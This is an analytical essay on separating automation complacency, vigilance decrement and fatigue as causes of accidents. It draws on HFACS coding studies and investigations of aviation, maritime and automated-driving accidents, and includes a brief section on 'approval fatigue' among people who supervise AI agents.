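Investigators can take a 72-hour sleep history to assess fatigue, but they have no widely used equivalent for complacency. The questionnaire Gawron describes would be a poor substitute, because an investigator would have to give it to someone who had just been in an accident and might face blame.

A similar two-step test is possible for complacency, though. The investigator would first use the automation's record of failures and the operator's other tasks to establish that the conditions for complacency were present. The investigator would then have to show that the operator checked less than required by a standard set before the accident. The equivalent of the Canadian question about management would be whether the organisation left enough time to meet that standard.

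Old records could then help separate the causes. Suppose the plant's software logs each time an operator opens the cooling-line display. If the operator opened it every five minutes in the first month and every forty minutes in the eleventh, whether rested or tired, complacency is the best explanation. If the gaps are short at the start of each watch and long after an hour, vigilance decrement is more likely. If they lengthen only after short sleep, fatigue is more likely. The investigator couldn't tell from the logs whether the operator took in what the display showed, but could use them to compare the operator's behaviour with what was normal for that person.

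### Sorting causes into codes

Safety analysts often use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) to sort the causes of accidents. *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, by Ergai, Cohen and colleagues, lists 19 categories. These cover the operator's errors, the conditions behind them, supervision and the wider organisation.

The categories don't match the three causes. *Proactive Safety Management in Trauma Care* lists distraction, inattention, mental fatigue and overconfidence under "adverse mental states", and illness and fatigue under "adverse physiological states". Counting adverse mental states therefore mixes tired people with overconfident ones, and counting fatigue requires looking in both categories. An investigator would probably classify a vigilance decrement as inattention, which doesn't show how long the operator had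 been watching.

The US military version has finer codes, including one for complacency. But the Department of Defense's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) Handbook* is meant for every occupation in the department, so the code isn't limited to people supervising automation. Rivero (2024) describes a soldier who put down a loaded rifle, hot from continuous fire, and left it pointing along the firing line. The heat set off a round that killed another soldier. The investigating board cited complacency, along with an untreated psychiatric disorder, a failure to enforce standards and an unsafe culture on the range. The soldier had no automated system to check, so using that code to count cases of overreliance on automation would wrongly include this death.

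Coders also disagree about which causes apply. In *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system*, 22 trained military officers used the military version to code an interview about a serious aviation incident. Overall agreement looked good, with an average kappa of 0.75 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect), but the officers agreed much more often about what had not contributed than about what had. On average, at least half of them agreed that a code was a cause for only 22.5% of the codes selected.

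Coders easily agree on which codes to leave out, because most codes have nothing to do with any one incident. If two coders each choose five causes from a list of 100 codes and have only one in common, they still agree on 92 codes, because they both chose the same one and both left out the same 91.

Broader categories don't necessarily solve the problem. *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (2011) reports that when air traffic controllers and human factors specialists coded military air traffic incidents, both groups reached low consensus even at the category level. These results cover many kinds of cause, so agreement on fatigue or complacency could be higher or lower. They are still good reason not to read much into a small year-to-year rise in either code.

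### Is complacency only a label?

Some critics think the concept of complacency is itself the problem. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) used complacency as their main example of a folk model, an everyday explanation that passes for a scientific one. They argued that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a broad idea into things researchers can measure, that nobody can prove such models wrong, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. They wanted researchers to pay less attention to inferred states of mind and more to how people perform.

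In a later essay, *The danger of losing situation awareness*, Dekker repeats the engineering psychologist John Flach's version of the circularity objection. Complacency is supposed to explain why people lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is going on around them, but the evidence for their complacency is that they lost awareness.

Dekker describes a criminal case in which the prosecution argued that an operator had lost situation awareness and was therefore criminally negligent in an accident that killed two people. De Winter had suggested in 2014 that researchers could treat concepts like situation awareness simply as measurements, without claiming that they represent something in the mind. Dekker replied that courts and investigators don't use them that way.

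Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) answered the 2004 critique and a related one from 2002. They cited a large body of experiments to defend the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings, and can distinguish them from performance. They also rejected the claim that the concepts are unfalsifiable.

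The dispute continues. According to *Human factors and ergonomics* (2025), a defence of the discipline, the 2008 reply "thoroughly debunked" the critique of situation awareness. Even if it did, that doesn't settle the dispute over complacency. Trust is a different concept, and people's trust ratings have not reliably indicated how closely they check a machine.

The better defence of complacency as a concept comes from experiments that measured checking directly. In the Berlin experiment, the researchers could observe the lack of checking without inferring it from the error, which avoids the circular reasoning Flach criticised. Predictions about complacency can also fail, as Thackray and Touchstone found with their air traffic task.

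These experiments also come close to what Dekker and Hollnagel asked for, because they measure performance, in this case how often someone opens a reading, rather than a state of mind. Dekker goes too far when he writes that Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki showed complacency to be nonsense. They argued only that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency.

The critics have a much stronger case against accident reports. A report that infers complacency from a missed signal has only renamed the outcome, and no evidence from that accident could prove the inference wrong. The critics are also right that the concept is overstretched, as the board's finding on the hot rifle illustrates. The 2008 reply doesn't solve these problems, because a good laboratory measure doesn't help when nobody took the measurement.

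### "Alarm fatigue" and "approval fatigue"

Labels for newer kinds of supervision have the opposite problem, because they include the word "fatigue" before anyone has checked for it. Alarm fatigue usually means responding slowly, or not at all, after hearing many alarms that needed no action. Approval fatigue is a similar idea for people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as editing files or sending messages. The agent asks permission before certain actions, and after many harmless requests the person may start approving them without reading.

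Someone can ignore alarms while fully rested. If only one alarm in twenty is real, a nurse or control-room operator may have learned to finish the current task before responding. That is closer to a judgement about the alarms than to a reduced capacity to work. Alarm fatigue also differs from automation complacency. A person with alarm fatigue discounts a fault that the machine has reported, whereas a complacent operator misses an unreported fault because they take silence to mean that all is well.

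Careless approval looks more like complacency, since people who have seen an agent behave well may stop examining what it proposes. But existing definitions of complacency don't clearly separate it from the other causes either. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), a UXmatters article about AI in the workplace, defines complacency as a tendency to become less vigilant and engaged as trust in an automated system grows. A reviewer who is bored, or whose attention declines after an hour, could seem to fit that description even if their trust hadn't changed.

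Approval rates can't identify the cause, and they barely show whether people are checking. If an agent makes 200 requests in a day and two are harmful, a reviewer who reads every request and judges it correctly approves 198, or 99%. A reviewer who reads nothing approves all 200. Their approval rates differ by one percentage point, even though only the first reviewer stopped the harmful actions.

Changes in how people supervise as they gain experience are just as ambiguous. A new user might approve every step, while an experienced one lets the agent run and interrupts when something looks wrong. An investigator who counted only approvals would think the experienced user had stopped supervising. More frequent interruptions might mean closer supervision, but people could also interrupt more because they are giving the agent harder work.

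A developer could check whether "fatigue" is the right word by planting harmless test requests that a careful reviewer should refuse and recording how many are approved. If reviewers approve more of them after short sleep, however reliable the agent has been, fatigue is a reasonable name for the problem. If they approve more late in a session and recover after a break, the problem looks like a vigilance decrement, perhaps with passive fatigue. If they start each morning rested but still approve more with every trouble-free week, the likely cause is complacency, which shorter shifts won't fix.

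## Five accidents examined for each cause

A developer can plant test requests to find out why a reviewer approves too much, but investigators can't rerun an accident. They have to rely on what the instruments recorded and what the survivors remember. In four of these five cases, investigators blamed reliance on automation, at least in part, and in the fifth, fatigue. The records support some of these findings much better than others.

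### China Airlines Flight 006, 1985

On 19 February 1985, a Boeing 747 with 274 people on board was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles at 41,000 feet when its outer right engine lost power. The autopilot kept the wings level by turning the control wheel further left. It could not use the rudder, the efficient way to counter uneven thrust, and it could turn the wheel only about 23 degrees. Once the wheel reached that limit, the aircraft began to roll to the right. The captain disconnected the autopilot, lost control in cloud and recovered at about 9,500 feet. Two people suffered serious injuries.

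The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) identifies the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the engine and failure to monitor the flight instruments properly. It lists the captain's over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing cause.

The flight data recorder shows how little time there was. The wheel reached its limit about a minute after the engine flamed out. Fifty seconds later the aircraft was banked 23 degrees to the right, and 17 seconds after that, 64 degrees.

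Both conditions for complacency were present. The autopilot had flown almost the whole route without trouble, and the captain had urgent competing work with the engine. But he was still checking some of the instruments. He noticed that the aircraft was slowing, changed the autopilot's mode to begin a descent, and then disconnected it to lower the nose faster. He did not notice that the aircraft was banking. A few minutes of neglect during a malfunction could be ordinary distraction, and there is no evidence of how often he had checked the instruments in the nine hours before the malfunction.

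Lack of practice is another possible explanation. In its training manual, Boeing told pilots to correct for a failed engine with the rudder until the control wheel was roughly centred. The captain made no rudder correction before losing control. He had handled engine failures on 11 simulator flights during his initial training but had never had one in the air.

A vigilance decrement fits poorly. The captain had returned to duty about two hours earlier, after a five-hour rest, while the first officer had been back for about three hours. Yet the first officer noticed the falling speed and the bank, and told the captain about them. The comparison is imperfect because the two had different jobs at the time, but it suggests that the captain's work on the engine mattered more than time on watch.

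The case for fatigue is stronger. It was 2:14 a.m. in Taipei, and on four recent nights the captain had gone to sleep by about 10 p.m. and woken at 7 or 8 a.m. He had slept for only about two hours in a bunk on the aircraft. The NTSB found little if any evidence that fatigue or monotony had impaired the flight engineer, and thought the first officer's performance was unaffected. Those findings don't rule out fatigue in the captain, because people differ greatly in how well they cope with lost sleep.

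The most useful missing record is the crew's conversation during the accident. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last 30 minutes and ran until after the landing, so it recorded over that conversation. The sleep history is also incomplete. The human-performance section gives the captain's usual sleeping hours for the nights of 14 to 17 February, but for the night before the flight it gives only the 15 hours and 20 minutes off duty. The evidence establishes distraction and makes fatigue plausible, but it does not prove complacency.

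### Royal Majesty, 1995

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. About 52 minutes later, the cable to its GPS antenna began to come loose. Without satellite data, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from speed and heading. The autopilot did not detect the change and stopped correcting for wind and current. The ship drifted about 17 miles off course and ran aground near Nantucket at 10:25 the following night, without injuries.

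The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) gives the probable cause as the watch officers' overreliance on the automated bridge system, the cruise line's failure to train them adequately, deficiencies in the system's design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on several signs that the ship was off course.

One person's tiredness or long watch cannot explain an error that lasted this long. Three officers took turns, with four hours on and eight hours off, so the error went unnoticed through nine successive watches. Suppose each watch had an even chance of missing the change for reasons of its own, such as an officer's bad night's sleep. If the watches were independent, all nine would miss it about once in 500 voyages. They were not independent, because each officer stood three of them. But even if an officer who missed the change once always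 missed it again, all three would miss it on only one voyage in eight.

A vigilance decrement has a similar problem as an explanation. A new officer took over every four hours, and detection is normally best at the start of a watch. The warning was also continuous rather than brief. The GPS receiver displayed "SOL" and "DR", meaning it had no valid satellite position and was using dead reckoning. The officers read their position from that same small screen every hour to plot it on the chart, and after the grounding they noticed the letters immediately.

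The explanation must therefore be something the watches had in common. One candidate is the design of the bridge. The GPS receiver chirped for only one second when it lost the satellite signal. It was in the chart room behind the main console, and the installer had not connected it to a louder alarm. A separate alarm compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own estimate, but once the GPS switched to dead reckoning, both used the same speed and heading data, so the two positions matched even as the ship drifted away from them.

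Complacency is the other possible cause. The navigation system had been accurate for three and a half years, and the NTSB concluded that the officers may have thought it unnecessary to use a second source of position. They had Loran-C, a radio navigation system that showed the ship's true position at the site of the grounding. The second officer said he did not use it to check the GPS. The chief officer said he had compared the two at 5 and 6 p.m. on the last day and found a difference of about a mile. But soon after 7 p.m. the ship passed a buoy that was probably 15 miles from the one he thought it was, so an actual comparison should have shown a much larger difference. Investigators concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

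The company required a position check at least every 30 minutes and the master required hourly plots, but neither rule called for a second source. The checks were inadequate mainly because of what the officers compared. Plotting the GPS position more often would not have helped, so a record of how often they checked would have been misleading.

The last watch provides the clearest evidence of overreliance. About half an hour into it, a lookout reported a yellow light. Lookouts then reported high red lights and, later, blue and white water directly ahead. The second officer acknowledged each report but did nothing. He also told the master that he had seen an expected buoy when he had not, partly because the GPS showed the ship on track. The lookouts had detected the signals for him, so a failure to detect them does not explain his inaction. He gave the map on the screen more weight than what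 people could see from the bridge.

Investigators cited the 1993 complacency experiment, among other research, to explain the poor monitoring. The experiment is not a close match, because its effect depended on participants having other tasks to do, and there is little sign that competing work overwhelmed these officers in calm seas. Years of reliable service from the equipment might produce complacency even without much competing work, and a laboratory session of an hour or two could not reveal that effect. One accident on a badly designed bridge is not enough to establish it.

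The NTSB concluded that fatigue was not a factor. The second officer reported sleeping about seven hours after his previous night watch and napping for two hours before his last watch. The chief officer usually slept about eight hours a day, in two parts. But investigators had no information about how the navigator, who stood the midnight-to-4 a.m. watch, had slept. If he was tired, that could help explain his own misses, but not those of the other two officers.

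An automatic log recorded, to the second, when the satellite data was lost. No similar record shows when anyone looked at the Loran-C receiver, so what we know of the officers' checking habits comes from their own testimony, some of which was wrong.

### Uber test vehicle in Tempe, 2018

In March 2018, an automated test vehicle operated by Uber struck and killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road at night in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system and take over if it failed. Investigators had cabin video showing where the operator had been looking and records of phone activity, the kind of evidence that was missing on the Royal Majesty.

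The NTSB concluded that the operator failed to monitor the road because they were looking at a personal phone. It named automation complacency in connection with the company, which had no adequate way to address it among its operators. This approach treats complacency as a foreseeable effect of the job that an employer should plan for, and does not require guessing whether the operator felt self-satisfied.

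The circularity objection doesn't apply to the video, because an observer who had never heard of the crash could use it to measure how long the operator looked away. Complacency also usually requires a competing task, and the phone provided one.

The vigilance decrement is a weaker explanation for the miss itself, because someone looking at a phone cannot detect a pedestrian however fresh their attention is. Time on task could still have contributed earlier, since a long, uneventful drive might make a person increasingly inclined to pick up a phone. Passive fatigue might do the same, because the phone relieves monotony. Video of the final minutes would look the same in either case.

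Video from the start of the shift and from earlier shifts would help tell the causes apart, much as the plant's display logs would. Phone records can't replace a sleep history, because a person who isn't using a phone may still be awake.

### Ford BlueCruise crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia, 2024

BlueCruise is Ford's hands-free system for partly automated driving. Early in 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using it hit stationary vehicles at night, eight days apart. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before the crashes. The table summarises the findings in the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

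| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Time of crash | 9:48 p.m. | 3:16 a.m. |
| Speed and limit | 74.7 mph, limit 70 | 72.4 mph, limit 45 in a work zone |
| People killed | 1 | 2 |
| Distraction of the Ford driver | Likely the car's navigation system | Likely a mobile phone |
| Alcohol or drugs in the Ford driver | Intoxication ruled out as a factor | Impairment from alcohol, perhaps worsened by cannabis |
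| Overreliance on automation | Named as a source of the distraction | Named, with misuse of the system, as a source of the distraction |
| Fatigue | Neither named nor ruled out in the findings | Neither named nor ruled out in the findings |

In both probable causes, the driver did not respond because of distraction, which stemmed from overreliance on the automation. In Philadelphia, impairment comes first in the explanation, and the contributing causes are the driver's speed and Ford's poor integration of its speed controls. In San Antonio, the contributing causes are the car's inability to detect the stationary vehicle and that vehicle's position in the middle of the motorway, where its driver may have stopped because of alcohol.

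The evidence for inadequate monitoring is better in the San Antonio accident. The car's driver-monitoring camera recorded the driver repeatedly glancing away from the road and looking back only briefly. Those brief looks reset the timer for the distraction alert, so the driver could keep looking away without triggering the alert. The NTSB described the driver's overreliance as depending too much on the system and failing to monitor it properly.

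That shows that the driver checked too little, but not that the automation was the reason, since people also look at navigation screens when driving by hand. To show that overreliance caused the distraction, investigators would need to compare the same driver's glances with BlueCruise on and off. If the glances away were much longer with the system on, and grew longer over months of use, complacency would be a good explanation. If they were just as long in manual driving, the driver was easily distracted with or without the system.

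The San Antonio records are too short to show what was normal for this driver. The NTSB charted the driver's gaze over the last five seconds before the crash, in which the car travelled about 170 metres. Separate data on driving modes and hands-off alerts cover part of the trip but stop about five and a half minutes before the crash.

In Philadelphia, even a complete gaze record could be misleading, because the monitoring system could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in the driver's line of sight to the road. The NTSB concluded that this would have let the driver use a phone without getting an alert. It found phone use likely but not certain, and the inference of overreliance depends partly on whether the driver was using one.

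Alcohol makes the Philadelphia crash much harder to interpret. It can slow a driver's responses and impair their judgement with or without automation, so the same driver might have hit the stopped cars while steering by hand. Overreliance may still have contributed if confidence in BlueCruise encouraged the driver to set out while impaired. That would be misuse of the system, but it would have begun before the driver had anything to monitor.

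In both places, a car ahead of the Ford swerved around the stationary vehicles moments before the crash. This shows that a driver could see the hazard in time to react, although the one in Philadelphia then lost control and hit a barrier. But two drivers are too few to serve as a baseline for manual driving, and they were also closer to the hazard and may have differed from the Ford drivers in sobriety, sleep and much else.

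The Philadelphia crash happened at 3:16 a.m., during the body clock's low period, which is a reason to investigate fatigue. The time of the San Antonio crash is a much weaker reason. Investigators didn't name fatigue as a probable cause of either crash, but they didn't list it among the factors they excluded either. A full sleep history for each driver would settle the question. A vigilance decrement is equally hard to assess without knowing how long each driver had been supervising the car since a break. Complacency is the most plausible of the three causes in San Antonio, but the evidence from Philadelphia isn't enough to distinguish complacency from the effects of alcohol.

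### Commodore Goodwill and L'Ecume II, 2022

At 5:35 a.m. on 8 December 2022, the cargo ship Commodore Goodwill collided with the trawler L'Ecume II off Jersey. The trawler sank and its three crew died. The Bahamas Maritime Authority investigated jointly with Jersey, and its report, *Commodore Goodwill v L'Ecume II* (2026), attributes the collision to poor decisions and poor lookout on both vessels. The report also concludes that fatigue had probably reduced the performance of the officer in charge of the cargo ship's bridge.

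That officer had seen the trawler about 20 minutes before the collision. At 5:25 he turned the ship 7 degrees to starboard, expecting this to be enough, and did not check. He then made a series of calls to prepare for arrival in Jersey. The lookout, who had been sent to breakfast and had just returned, saw on the radar that the two vessels were on course to collide. He tried to tell the officer, but found him on the phone and did not interrupt. The officer then sent him outside to uncover the docking controls, which he had to do facing backwards. Two minutes before the collision, the officer decided the trawler was too close and made another small turn. At about the same time, the trawler turned towards the ship's new path.

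On the trawler, the skipper was almost certainly in the generator room, leaving the bridge without a certificated watchkeeper. He had been investigating an electrical fault, a task that competed with keeping watch. The fault affected the bridge alarm, which checks that the person on watch is still responding. The owner had installed the alarm to guard against fatigue after the trawler ran aground in 2020 with a deckhand asleep on watch. Ashore, the only traffic watch officer had left the screens for a toilet break at 5:27 and got back just after the collision.

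#### What the fatigue estimate means

The cargo ship's two second officers had recently adopted "rolling eights", a pattern of eight hours on duty and eight off. The officer on the bridge had started at 1 a.m., so his last planned rest ran from 5 p.m. to 1 a.m. The pattern did not meet the prescribed minimum rest in 24 hours, though both men said it left them better rested than the old one.

Investigators had no data on how much either man had slept. They asked fatigue specialists to run a computer model that predicts sleep from a work schedule, then predicts performance from that sleep and the time of day. The results describe an average person working the planned hours.

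| Prediction for 5:35 a.m. | Rolling eights | Previous pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Performance, where 100% is best and below 77% counts as elevated fatigue | 69.5% | 71.1% |
| Increase in reaction time | 43.8% | 40.6% |
| Likelihood of a lapse in attention, compared with a rested person | 5.3 times | 4.9 times |

The model is good evidence about the schedule. It predicts that an average officer would be tired at that hour under either pattern, so the recent change made little difference. The Bahamas Maritime Authority therefore aimed its recommendation at the rules on how many crew a ship needs, not at the officers who had changed the pattern.

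The estimate is much weaker evidence about one officer on one morning. The published figures assume average sleep, with half an hour on either side of a shift to wind down or get ready. An officer who slept soundly for seven of his eight hours off would have been in better condition than the model predicts, and one who lay awake would have been in worse. The specialists warned that nobody can apply the result to a specific individual. Yet the headline *Tired Condor crew's attention was five times more likely to lapse* (Davies, 2026) presented the estimate as a fact about this crew, even though the model did not cover the lookout's hours.

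The figure of 5.3 is also a comparison and not a probability. If a rested person had a lapse on 1% of occasions (an invented figure), the tired person would have one on 5.3%, and would still respond normally about 95% of the time. Suppose investigators knew that a lapse had caused the collision. They could then estimate that a rested officer would have avoided it in about 81% of such cases:

share of lapses due to fatigue = (5.3 − 1) / 5.3 = 0.81

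But they didn't know that, and the officer's behaviour doesn't look like a lapse. A lapse or microsleep lasts seconds, but the officer misjudged the situation for about eight minutes while making phone calls, working through a checklist and watching the trawler. Tiredness can also impair judgement, but the 5.3 does not measure that.

#### Other explanations for the officer's decisions

The Bahamas Maritime Authority matched the officer's conduct to a list of fatigue symptoms, citing his focus on the checklist, his misjudgement of the passing distance and his failure to see how serious the situation was. A rested officer who routinely accepted small gaps might have done the same. The master's orders required a distance of at least one nautical mile from other vessels. The officer told investigators that he generally used half a mile for smaller vessels and was comfortable with the fifth of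 a mile he expected this time. The master rarely got a call about a close pass. When the officer took over that morning, the ship was already on course to pass between two vessels, about half a mile from each.

The bridge team's use of alarms supports the same conclusion. At least one radar was in alarm the entire time the officer was in charge, with the sound off. The alarm settings did not match how the crew sailed, so alarms were too frequent to be informative.

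This accident is a poor example of automation complacency, though the officer might have been complacent in the everyday sense. The radar was working and had calculated that the vessels would pass dangerously close, but he judged the distance by eye instead, so he relied on the automation too little. A vigilance decrement is also an unconvincing explanation, because he had detected the trawler early and had been in charge of the bridge for only 43 minutes, after other duties at the stern.

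Competing work is the best-supported cause, since the officer, the lookout and the trawler's skipper were all occupied with it at the critical time. Fatigue may well have made the officer worse at dividing his attention. To find out, investigators would need to know how much he had actually slept and how he behaved when rested. Tracking data from earlier voyages might show how closely he passed other vessels on daytime watches after good sleep. If he passed just as closely then, habit would explain most of what he did, but if he left much more room, the case for fatigue would be far stronger.

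### Evidence that would separate the causes

Each investigation had at least one useful record, but none had all three of a measured sleep history, a long record of where the person looked and a history of their checking habits. The table shows which patterns would favour each cause. The patterns are most informative in combination, and more than one cause may be present.

| Evidence | Favours automation complacency | Favours a vigilance decrement | Favours fatigue |
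|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep history | Checks are rare even after good sleep | Detection declines during a watch even after good sleep | Performance is worse after short sleep or long wakefulness than when the same person is rested |
| Time since last break | Checks are rare even just after a break | Detection is good after a break, then falls | Performance is poor soon after a break, or improves only briefly |
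| Gaze record | An alert person looks at other things, or glances at the display too briefly to read it | The person looks at the display but misses more as the watch goes on | Eyelids droop or close, or responses stop for several seconds |
| Past checking habits | Checks become rarer or shallower over weeks of trouble-free operation | Checks decline within each watch and recover by the next | Checks vary with sleep and time of day, not with experience of the machine |
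| Competing tasks | Misses are concentrated in periods with other work to do | Misses increase over time even without other work | Performance also suffers on the other work |
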